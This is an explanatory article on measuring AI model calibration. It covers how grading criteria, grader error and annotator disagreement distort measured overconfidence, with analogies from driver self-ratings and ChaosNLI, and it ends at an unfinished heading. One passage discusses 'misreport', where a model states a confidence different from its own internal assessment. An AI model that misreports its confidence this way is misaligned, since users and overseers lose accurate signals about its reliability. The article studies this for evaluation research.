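# Value disagreement and miscalibration in evaluations of AI model confidence

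## What calibration measures, and why a confident model may be marked wrong

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Researchers now test AI models the same way, by comparing the confidence a model attaches to its answers with how often those answers are right. They call the model overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its success rate. To make this comparison, researchers have to pass or fail every answer. But for much of what AI models now do, such as writing reports, fixing software, and analyzing data, people can reasonably disagree about which work should pass.

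Suppose an AI agent writes 100 research reports and gives them, on average, an 80% chance of being right. Graders pass 55, so the agent looks overconfident by 25 percentage points. But nobody checked that the agent and the graders meant the same thing by "right". The agent may have counted a report as right when its conclusions were sound, while the graders also required a source for every figure. If so, part of the gap comes from the difference in standards, and that part would remain even if the agent judged its own abilities better.

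Gaps this large or larger occur in practice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs, then asked a reviewing agent built on the same model how likely each finished repair was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with an actual pass rate of 35%, 77% compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt excerpts in the paper use "P(success)" before the work starts and "P(correct)" once it is done. An engineer could take either phrase to mean that the repair fixes the reported fault, that it also breaks nothing else, or that it passes tests the reviewer cannot see.

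### Where a confidence figure comes from

A model's confidence is the probability it states, or its output implies, that its answer or work is successful. The simpler way to measure it is to ask the model for a number. The other way uses the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds behavior as a third measure, since hedging or declining to answer also conveys doubt to users.

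The signals can differ widely on the same question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares them on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. Depending on the model, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities. A large part of the measured overconfidence in these results therefore depends on which signal the evaluator picks, apart from any question about grading.

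### The standard measures

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct, for every value of *p*. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time meets the definition, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

To see how far a model departs from the ideal, researchers sort its answers into bins of similar confidence and plot the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. This plot is the reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

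ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin *i* and N is the total number of answers. For example, 100 answers might fall into two bins. Forty have an average confidence of 0.85, and 26 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.65. This bin contributes 40/100 × 0.20 = 0.08. The other sixty have an average confidence of 0.55, and 39 of them are correct, also an accuracy of 0.65. This bin contributes 60/100 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the ECE is 0.14.

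The model in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE ignores that difference in direction. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus the recorded success rate, keeps the sign. Here it is 0.67 − 0.65, or only 2 points, because the opposite errors partly cancel, while the ECE for the same hundred answers is 0.14. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for this reason. The eleven models it tested stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of questions right, a gap of 9 points, but the gap depended strongly on difficulty. In the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability of success was 9.6%. On easy science questions, the models were mostly underconfident.

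ECE has other weaknesses. Its value shifts with the choice of bins, a problem that Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, propose to avoid by having annotators assign numerical scores to individual items. And a model can push its ECE toward zero just by quoting its overall accuracy every time. The Brier score closes that loophole. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

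Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by reporting the probability they believe. The score comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. Always forecasting the observed frequency of rain, three days in ten, would have scored 0.42. (The original formula sums over both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice those of the formula above.) Weather is an easy case because a rain gauge settles the outcome, but the paper opens by describing how hard meteorologists found it to agree on "a scale of goodness for weather forecasts".

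Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, subtracting 20 points from each leaves it unchanged, while the overconfidence gap shrinks by 20 points.

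Models can have almost no discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for discrimination on finished repairs. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 self-evaluations by 13 models. Mean confidence was only 0.005 higher when the self-evaluation was correct than when it was wrong. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, confidence was higher when the self-evaluation was wrong.

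### The recorded verdict as an input

All of these measures need only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as an advantage. They argue that most benchmarks already supply both, so developers could report calibration immediately, yet none of the nine recent technical reports and model cards they reviewed does so. But the calculation assumes that each label is correct, so a wrong or contestable label changes the result just as a wrong confidence score would.

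Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that the way answers are marked can change whether correcting a model's confidence appears to help. They had two models answer open-ended questions and state their confidence, then fitted rules for correcting that confidence, using labels from exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the wording of a reference answer. On 141 held-out answers, the corrected confidences beat the raw ones by 0.239 Brier points under exact matching but were worse by 0.103 under human annotators' labels. The answers and confidences were the same in both comparisons. On fresh questions the second difference shrank to 0.017, with an interval that includes zero, so the size of the reversal may not carry over. The reversal occurred because exact matching had rejected 48 of the 115 answers that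 humans judged correct, mostly because of paraphrases and incomplete or faulty references, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Human annotators judged 82% of the answers correct and exact matching only 48%, so a model with an accurate average confidence of 82% would have looked 34 points overconfident.

Errors in the verdicts do the most harm when they are biased in one direction. The central finding of *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics* holds when 10 to 30% of the judges' labels are artificially flipped. That is good evidence that random errors don't explain the finding, but it does less to rule out a judge who consistently marks one type of correct answer wrong. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show how such bias affects AUROC. They scored eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty with seven automatic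 definitions of correctness, and the ranking changed with the definition. Answer length explained part of this. Some word-overlap scores favor short answers, and some uncertainty estimates rise with length, so the two agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

Papers disagree slightly about how random label errors affect AUROC. Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC under such errors as noisy but unbiased, meaning that no method gains an advantage over another. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives a pull toward 0.5 whenever true discrimination is better than chance. This pull may matter little when comparing methods, but it matters quite a lot when judging how well a model's confidence separates its good work from its bad, because random grading errors make that separation look weaker than it is.

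### Rubrics and agreement between graders

When work has no single reference answer, evaluators usually write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring it. For the research reports, the criteria might be that the conclusion follows from the evidence, every figure has a source, and the report answers the question. Evaluators then often have several people grade the same items and calculate how much the graders agree.

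Raw agreement flatters the graders, since two people who tick boxes at random will often tick the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They both choose "statement" 20 times and both choose "request" 50 times, so observed agreement is 0.70. One of them uses "statement" for 30 utterances overall and the other for 40. By chance alone they would agree on "statement" with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and on "request" with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, for an expected agreement of 0.54. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance as a share of what was achievable:

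κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

In this case, seventy percent agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. According to Artstein and Poesio, a low kappa may mean that some graders are wrong or that the scheme does not suit the material. They also warn that high agreement does not show that the graders are right, since two observers may share a prejudice. The same caution applies to grading confidence, because graders may agree perfectly on a standard that the model does not share.

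Measured calibration can also worsen when graders disagree. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, one small model had an ECE of 0.051 on the 1,887 decisions where human annotators were unanimous and 0.209 on the 213 where they split two to one. The split items may also have been harder to score, so the increase does not isolate the effect of doubtful labels. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows a more basic flaw in measuring ECE against a majority vote, which is that it penalizes even a classifier whose probabilities exactly match the distribution of annotators' votes.

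### Splitting the gap

Two quantities that evaluations seldom record would settle the dispute over the 100 reports. One is the share of reports that succeed by the agent's own success criterion, the rule by which it decides that a report is right. The other is the share that succeed by the graders' criterion when someone applies it without mistakes. Write C for mean confidence, M for the success rate by the model's criterion, G for the success rate by the graders' criterion, and R for the recorded pass rate. Then

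C − R = (C − M) + (M − G) + (G − R)

This equation is an identity because M and G each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel whatever their values. It is useful because each bracket isolates a different kind of problem.

Suppose a careful investigation finds that 74 of the 100 reports meet the agent's criterion and 58 meet the graders'. With the original figures of 0.80 and 0.55, the split is

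0.80 − 0.55 = (0.80 − 0.74) + (0.74 − 0.58) + (0.58 − 0.55)

or 25 points = 6 + 16 + 3. By its own standard the agent expected 80 good reports and produced 74, so it overrated its work by 6 points. Call this the self-assessment term. Another 16 points are criterion mismatch: reports that the agent rightly considered sound and that the graders, with their stricter rule about sources, rightly failed. The last 3 points are grader error, a net three reports that met the graders' own criterion and still received a fail. An evaluator who publishes the 25-point gap as overconfidence has overstated the agent's misjudgment about fourfold.

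The self-assessment term can come from epistemic error or misreport. In an epistemic error, the model's belief about its success is wrong by the criterion it is using. In a misreport, the model states a confidence that differs from what its own assessment supports. For example, a model might internally put its chances at 75% but write 80% because training has rewarded an assured tone. Of the 6 points in the self-assessment term, 5 would then be misreport and 1 would be epistemic error.

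Separating these requires some access to the model beyond its stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate whether its forecasts would prove correct. The probes' estimates had a much lower ECE than the stated confidence, both for that model and for two others. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues further that models already contain the information needed for good calibration but do not express it in their stated confidence. In its experiments, the internal direction that tracks accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence, and steering the second to match the first improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Both results suggest that misreport is part of the problem, but they do not quite prove it. A probe learns from outcomes how internal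 states relate to correct answers, and the model itself may never have combined that information into anything that could be called a belief.

The terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If the agent had stated 55% on average, the self-assessment term would be −19 points, and −19 + 16 + 3 = 0. The evaluation would show no overconfidence, even though the agent badly underrated its work by its own standard and the graders applied a different one. Cancellation can also happen within a term. A mismatch of 16 points could mean that 16 reports satisfied only the agent, or that 26 satisfied only the agent and 10 satisfied only the graders. A small net figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent and the graders agree.

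ECE does not divide this way. Within each bin, the three terms still add up to the difference between confidence and recorded accuracy, but ECE takes the absolute value of that difference, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the agent underrates itself by 10 points in one bin and the mismatch is 16 points in the opposite direction. The bin's error is 6 points. If the agent's self-assessment became fully accurate, the error would rise to 16, and ECE would rate the model as worse calibrated even though its self-assessment had improved. An evaluator who wants both bin-level detail and a clean split has to keep the signed terms for each bin and leave out the absolute values.

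### Why confidence and verdicts cannot identify the causes

An ordinary evaluation measures C and R. The identity also contains M and G, which the data don't determine. Every row of this table would produce the same records.

| What happened | M | G | Self-assessment | Mismatch | Grader error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.74 | 0.58 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| The agent misjudged its work | 0.55 | 0.55 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
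| The standards differed | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| The graders made mistakes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Large causes partly offset | 0.90 | 0.50 | −10 | 40 | −5 |

More data of the same kind does not help. A million reports would fix C and R to several decimal places but leave the table unchanged. Item-by-item records do not help either. If the agent gave report 37 a confidence of 90% and the report failed, we still can't tell whether the agent overlooked a flaw, did not regard it as a flaw, or was right that there was none. Finding out requires a different kind of data, such as a second round of grading or a separate probability from the model for each of the two criteria.

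Recalibration can hide the problem. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the pass rate observed at that confidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that it reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for a prompt telling the reviewer to look for bugs. The adjusted confidence predicts well what the grader will record, and it would do so equally well in every row of the table. If the grader's verdicts are wrong, the curve is fitted to those errors too. Feng and colleagues fitted correction rules to exact-match labels, and the rules in effect lowered confidence in correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. When only answers above 80% confidence were accepted, using these rules instead of raw confidence led to 57.4 fewer correct answers accepted per 100 and only 7.8 more wrong ones rejected.

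Of the three terms, grader error is usually the easiest to estimate, because an evaluator can have people recheck a sample of verdicts. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, reports such a check of its automatic judge. The judge agreed with a human on 96.5% of sampled answers (kappa 0.93), and six of its seven mistakes were too strict while one was too lenient. Those figures imply a sample of about 200, in which the judge's mistakes lowered measured accuracy by a net 2.5 points. If the sample is representative, this judge would by itself create an overconfidence gap of roughly that size. Calculating this requires knowing the direction of the mistakes, because 96.5% agreement alone is compatible with anything from 3.5 points of extra overconfidence to 3.5 points less.

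### Which disagreements are about values

Whether a verdict is an error depends on the criterion it is judged by. Feng and colleagues relabeled answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of question-answering results whose labels record whether an answer agrees with a reference list. They estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually true. Those verdicts are grader error if the collection's criterion is truth. If the criterion is agreement with the list, the verdicts are right, and a model that aimed at truth faces a criterion mismatch. The evaluator therefore has to state which criterion was intended.

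Criterion mismatch, in turn, covers situations that call for different remedies. Return to the sources in the research reports. The instructions may have told the agent to give a source for every figure, and the agent may have left that rule out of account when it estimated its chances. The two criteria differ, but the instruction had already decided which one applied, and the fault is a failure to follow it. (If the agent did apply the rule and wrongly believed that it had sourced everything, there is no mismatch at all, and the case belongs under epistemic error.)

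It is also possible that nobody told the agent about sources. In that case, the graders held it to a rule it could at best have guessed, and the remedy is to write the rule down. A similar problem may explain a result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared the scores of AI judges given written criteria with those of human raters working from each benchmark's original instructions. On six of seven sets of material with graded scales, all three language models and Jev, a model built to return verdicts without any text, scored the work lower than the people did. The paper notes that unstated conventions among the raters could produce this gap. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and the paper gives label noise and a common offset as possible causes. The data do not single out one explanation.

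The agent and the graders have a value disagreement when each knows the other's criterion, both criteria are defensible, and they still differ over what matters. For example, the agent might hold that a short report with a sound conclusion serves a busy reader best, while the graders might hold that even a sound conclusion is of little use if nobody can trace it. Telling the agent the graders' rule would let it predict their verdicts and lower its confidence in a pass, but would not show that it had been mistaken about the quality of its reports. As a rough test, a mismatch that disappears once the criterion is written down came from missing information, and one that persists, with reasons on both sides, is probably about values.

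Graders differ among themselves in the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates genuine differences in how people interpret a rating task from lapses of attention. It does this using the set of ratings a person would consistently endorse when working carefully. A recorded rating outside that person's own set is an error, but if two careful people have different sets, their disagreement is real. The paper adds that a careful rater may find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable for the same piece of work. Ordinary pass-or-fail grading hides this by forcing the rater to choose one. Calibration formulas then count the choice as a plain success or failure, although it is neither a mistake nor a considered judgment against the work.

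## Drivers who rate themselves above average

Long before anyone measured the confidence of AI models, psychologists had to ask whether people who rate themselves highly are mistaken or using a different standard. Their usual example is driving. In 1981 the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked people in the United States and Sweden to place themselves in one of ten equal groups of drivers, ordered by skill. According to Don Moore, in *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, 93% of the Americans and 68% of the Swedes put themselves above the median. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. The name is slightly inaccurate, because most drivers can be better than average if a few terrible ones lower the average, but no more than half can be above the median.

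That limit applies to a single ranking. Suppose one driver values caution, another values speed, and each is good at what he or she values. Each comes first by his or her own ranking, and the same could be true of a whole population of such drivers. Moore concludes that all of them could then be right. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) also trace inflated self-ratings to self-serving definitions of success. Yet they mention a survey in which 94% of college professors called their work above average, a perception they say "cannot possibly be true". The two positions are compatible because each professor could be right by his or her own ranking even though they cannot all be right by a shared one.

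### Vague traits and fixed lists

If people rate themselves above average because they each define a trait in their own way, the effect should be smaller for traits that can be defined in fewer ways. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested this in 1989 and found that people rated themselves more favorably on traits that cover many kinds of behavior, such as sensitivity, than on narrow ones, such as punctuality. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because people who are always late are probably told so more often than people who are insensitive.

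*A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) describes a further experiment that varied how freely people could define a trait. Some participants had to build their definition from a list of six attributes, others from four or two, and a control group got no list. The above-median effect shrank as the list got shorter. In *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, Logg, Haran and Moore (2018) found that the wish to think well of oneself inflated self-ratings, but that here too a clearer standard or a clearer definition of the trait reduced or removed the inflation.

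So people interpret vague words in their own favor, but this doesn't show that they held their definitions beforehand. Dunning and McElwee (1995), in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, led participants to change their self-descriptions in a self-serving direction, and the participants tended to do so by revising their idea of the trait. Similarly, a driver might decide after a speeding ticket that speed is the mark of skill. The driver and the police would then apply different criteria, but it is hard to call this a disagreement over values if the driver changes criteria with each change in their driving record.

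### What drivers think others would say

Roy and Liersch (2013), in *I am a better driver than you think*, asked whether drivers realize that other people may define good driving differently. Across four experiments, 638 students in San Diego rated their own driving as a percentile and estimated the percentile others would give them. A rating of 50 meant better than half of other people.

| Experiment and condition | Own rating | Rating expected from others | Difference |
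|---|---|---|---|
| 1: driving in general | 70.4 | 65.2 | 5.1 |
| 2: driving in general | 66.6 | 60.6 | 6.0 |
| 2: one specific skill | 63.8 | 61.4 | 2.4 |
| 3: no definition | 72.4 | 67.0 | 5.4 |
| 3: definition shown | 71.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| 3: definition imposed | 69.3 | 68.0 | 1.3 |
| 4: driving in general | 66.3 | 60.7 | 5.6 |

The students expected others to think a little less of their driving than they did themselves. In the first experiment, they also ranked seven skills, such as alertness, braking and signaling, by how important each was to them and how important they thought it was to others. The two rankings correlated at 0.56 on average, where 1 would mean that a student expected complete agreement. The students considered themselves better drivers by their own definition than by the one they attributed to others. They gave themselves 81 points out of 100 on the skill they valued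 most and 63 on the one they valued least. When Roy and Liersch reordered the same scores by what each student thought others valued, the top and bottom skills scored 76 and 72.

In the second experiment, one group was asked about a single skill to remove the vagueness. The difference fell from 6.0 to 2.4 points, but with groups of about 80, a drop that size could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment supplied a ten-point definition from the National Safety Council, with items ranging from seat belts to tailgating. One group never saw the list, another read it, and a third had to use it for both ratings. Using the list cut the difference to 1.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Just reading it changed almost nothing. Roy and Liersch infer that students knew other definitions existed and preferred their own. This looks like a value disagreement by the rough test that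 a mismatch about values persists after someone writes the criterion down. However, the students who only read the list may never have connected it with the question.

In the last experiment, 44 of the 80 students expected others to rate them lower than they rated themselves. When Roy and Liersch asked them which rating was accurate, 20 said only their own, 17 said both and 7 said the others'. More than half allowed that a less flattering view of their driving could be correct, which you would not expect from people who are simply fooling themselves.

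But the table also contains the main evidence that private definitions don't fully explain the better-than-average effect. If they did, students who had to share a definition should have rated themselves near 50 on average, but they averaged 69.3. The control group averaged 72.4, so the imposed definition lowered ratings by only 3.1 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Roy and Liersch accept that private definitions cannot explain the bias in full. The 3-point drop may understate the effect of private definitions, since the list ends with "cautious, aware and responsible", words that people can also define to suit themselves. The students may also have been better drivers than most. Nobody tested their driving, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining 19 points above 50 was error.

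### A model in which both drivers are right

Santos-Pinto and Sobel show that the effect can arise among people who make no mistakes. In their model, people disagree about how much each skill contributes to an ability. They put their limited effort into the skills they think matter, then judge everyone, including themselves, by their own weighting of the skills.

Take two skills, parking and driving on ice, at levels k₁ and k₂. A driver who gives them weights w₁ and w₂ measures ability as

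ability = w₁√k₁ + w₂√k₂

The square roots mean that each extra hour of practice on a skill adds less than the one before. (The model allows other exponents between 0 and 1.) Anna drives in a city and uses weights of 2 for parking and 1 for ice. Ben lives with long winters and uses 1 and 2. Both have 100 hours to practice, and each hour adds one unit of skill. The best split is in proportion to the squares of the weights, so Anna spends 80 hours on parking and 20 on ice, and Ben does the reverse. Their scores are:

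| Whose weights | Anna's ability | Ben's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's (2 and 1) | 2√80 + √20 ≈ 22.4 | 2√20 + √80 ≈ 17.9 |
| Ben's (1 and 2) | √80 + 2√20 ≈ 17.9 | √20 + 2√80 ≈ 22.4 |
| Equal (1 and 1) | √80 + √20 ≈ 13.4 | √20 + √80 ≈ 13.4 |

Each driver is 25% better than the other by their own weights, and they tie with equal weights. Neither is wrong about how well anyone parks. Anna could even predict that Ben would rank her second, much as the San Diego students expected others to rate them less favorably. Ben would need about 156 hours of practice, split in his usual way, for Anna to consider him her equal. In a larger population, she would therefore rank herself above many drivers who have practiced more than she has, if they spent that time mostly on skills she gives less weight.

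Santos-Pinto and Sobel prove the general version. If people choose their skills this way, and their budgets are unrelated to their opinions, then at least 10% will place themselves in the top 10%, at least half in the top half, and so on for every percentage. When people with different opinions also choose different skills, "at least" becomes "more than". Under further assumptions, self-ratings also rise when people disagree more about a skill's importance, and when more skills might count. The result about the number of skills fits the experiment with lists of two, four and six attributes.

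In a rival account, people start with the skills they have and then give those skills more weight. Santos-Pinto and Sobel note that most of their results would have counterparts in such a model, so the better-than-average effect alone isn't enough to tell which account is right. They suggest looking at traits that nobody can improve through practice. If tall basketball players consider height more important than short ones do, their height has shaped their view of what makes a good player. Santos-Pinto and Sobel knew of no study that had tested this.

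Hard tasks are a more serious problem for the theory. In a 1999 study by the psychologist Justin Kruger, students rated themselves above their peers at riding a bicycle and using a computer mouse, but below them at juggling and programming. Kruger also found that students considered the hard abilities more ambiguous than the easy ones. If ambiguity were the main cause of high self-ratings, students should have rated themselves higher on the hard abilities. Santos-Pinto and Sobel concede that their argument about ambiguity doesn't explain these results. They suggest instead that people have more opportunity to improve at easy tasks, but say they have no realistic model of how people choose skills in which most people would rate themselves below average.

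### Three kinds of overconfidence

Part of the confusion comes from the word "overconfidence", which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, use for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher relative to others than you do. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, as when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the length of the Nile, but fewer than half of the ranges do.

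Differing criteria can easily explain apparent overplacement, because a person's rank depends on what the ranking measures. They can explain overestimation only when people can disagree about what counts as doing well. They cannot explain overprecision in estimates of the Nile's length, because everyone means the same thing by its length.

Moore and Healy explain the first two kinds without any difference in definitions. After a quiz, people have an unreliable feeling about how they did, so a reasonable estimate lies between that feeling and what they expected beforehand:

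estimated score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × feeling

Here w is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the feeling is less reliable. Suppose a student expects 5 out of 10 but feels after a hard quiz that she got 1. With w at 0.25, she estimates 2. She knows less about how others did, so for them she uses a w of 0.5 and estimates 3. If everyone scored 1, she has overestimated her own score and still wrongly believes that she did worse than the rest. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she uses the same weights and estimates 8 for herself and 7 for others, so she underestimates her own score and wrongly believes that she did better than the rest.

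Their experiment found this pattern. Eighty-two people each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and earned money for high scores and for accurate predictions. On the hard quizzes, they averaged 0.71 correct answers but thought they had 1.50, yet they placed themselves too low relative to others by 1.36 questions. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 questions and placed themselves too high by 0.48. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that should have contained the actual score 90.5% of the time did so 73.1% of the time. The theory does not explain this overprecision.

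Value disagreement can't explain the overestimation of 0.79 questions on the hard quizzes. The participants and the experimenters counted the same thing, correct answers out of ten, and the participants lost money by misjudging it. Unless the answer key was wrong, the whole gap is self-assessment error, even if it came from sensible guessing rather than vanity. Results on a well-known logic test were similar. Social Science Space reports that the lowest-scoring quarter of students got 10 of 20 questions right and the highest-scoring quarter got 17, while both groups estimated their scores at about 14.

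The same theory offers a second explanation for why Svenson's drivers rated themselves above average. Driving is easy for most people who do it regularly, and they know less about other people's driving than about their own. Moore and Healy point out that experienced drivers think they are better than average, while beginners, who find driving hard, think they are worse. This could account for some of the 19 points that remained even with the National Safety Council's list.

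### Payment and fixed criteria

Respondents might also be boasting. Paying them for accuracy should then lower their ratings, but Moore writes that payment does not come close to eliminating overplacement. That result also counts against private definitions, because to pay for accuracy a researcher has to choose a measure and rank people on it. The evidence is fairly thin, though. In *Overconfidence is universal?*, Muthukrishna, Heine and colleagues mention one earlier study in which incentives left Americans' overconfidence unchanged and another in which it rose. They also criticize the usual practice of counting any rating above the 50th percentile as overconfident, since many of those people really are above it. When they compared predicted with actual ranks on math and empathy tests in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, overconfidence varied with the task, the population and the incentives.

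People are overconfident even in competitions, where the criterion is fixed and feedback is regular. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman et al.) compared managers' predictions of their place in a tournament with forecasts based on their past results. It found that 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident, and that experience did not eliminate the overconfidence. According to *Unskilled and optimistic*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) found that chess and poker players predicted better tournament results than they achieved.

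The largest of these studies is also about chess, where a player's Elo rating is public and calculated from game results. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of almost 19 years' experience. On average, the players put their ability 89 points above their rating, enough to score about five of every eight points against an opponent at their actual rating. Top-rated players were calibrated, and low-rated players overestimated themselves the most. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. This suggests that the gap was not just a matter of ratings lagging behind real improvement, which would have meant that the claim and the rating measured different things.

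## A hundred annotators and one majority label

For many of the tasks that researchers use to test AI models, the only standard is what people answer, and researchers usually reduce those answers to one "correct" label by majority vote. This does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, but when people split, the label doesn't show how many dissented, and a model that represents the split accurately can look miscalibrated.

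The standard data set for studying this is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built for a task called natural language inference. Annotators read a context and a statement, then decide whether the context makes the statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). About half of the items come from SNLI, a collection built on photo captions. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a recent paper that still uses ChaosNLI, explains that people wrote three statements for each caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The other half come from MNLI, which covers a wider range of speech and writing. (ChaosNLI also has a third part with a different task, which the figures here leave out.)

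Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 items for which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the winning label. One caption describes a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the statement to be judged is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The first five annotators voted three to two for entailment over neutral, and the next hundred split evenly. Both labels make sense. People under parachutes usually land safely, but the caption doesn't mention safety, and gliding is not quite falling.

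| Context, shortened | Statement | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person gliding with a parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A woman on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| An elderly woman making a design on a loom | The woman is sewing | 35 | 31 | 34 |

The first five annotators had voted three to two for entailment on the headphones item, so the larger vote reversed the label. Reversals occurred on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Those rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose items with three-to-two votes, which are the most likely to flip. The reversals make up about 4% and 5% of the full collections, which have about 10,000 items each. ChaosNLI is therefore good for studying how disagreement affects calibration, but not for estimating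 how common disagreement is.

Even the majority label from 100 annotators can change with a different group. When another 100 people labeled samples of 200 items, their majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The vote shares were much steadier. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the two groups' shares were 0.06 apart on SNLI, while the closest model that Nie and colleagues tested was 0.22 from the human votes.

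### Always right, and still miscalibrated

Baan and colleagues use these votes to show a flaw in expected calibration error (ECE). They imagine a classifier, the oracle, that reproduces the hundred votes exactly. For the parachute item, it gives 50% to entailment, 50% to neutral and nothing to contradiction. The oracle answers with its most probable label, which is by construction the majority label, so it is always correct. Its confidence is the share of people who chose that label, which is below 100% whenever anyone dissented. Its confidence is therefore lower than its accuracy, and its ECE is above zero.

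For the three items in the table, the oracle's confidence is 0.50, 0.93 and 0.35, and all three answers count as correct. (ChaosNLI records the parachute tie as entailment, and we can assume the oracle breaks it the same way.) If each item falls in its own bin, the errors are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.65, and the ECE is 0.41. To lower the ECE, the oracle would have to put nearly 100% on "sewing" being a correct description of work at a loom, although 65 of 100 people didn't choose that label.

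On the whole SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE is 0.25. Since its accuracy is 1 and its confidence never exceeds that, its average confidence must be 0.75. The overconfidence gap is −25 points, which would normally mean that the classifier underrates itself. But 0.75 is also the average chance that a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the oracle's answer. If that is the criterion behind its probabilities, the split from the first section reads

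0.75 − 1.00 = (0.75 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 1.00) + (1.00 − 1.00)

The self-assessment term is zero. Grader error is also zero, assuming the evaluator wants the majority label and has recorded it correctly, so all 25 points of apparent underconfidence come from criterion mismatch.

### What temperature scaling repairs

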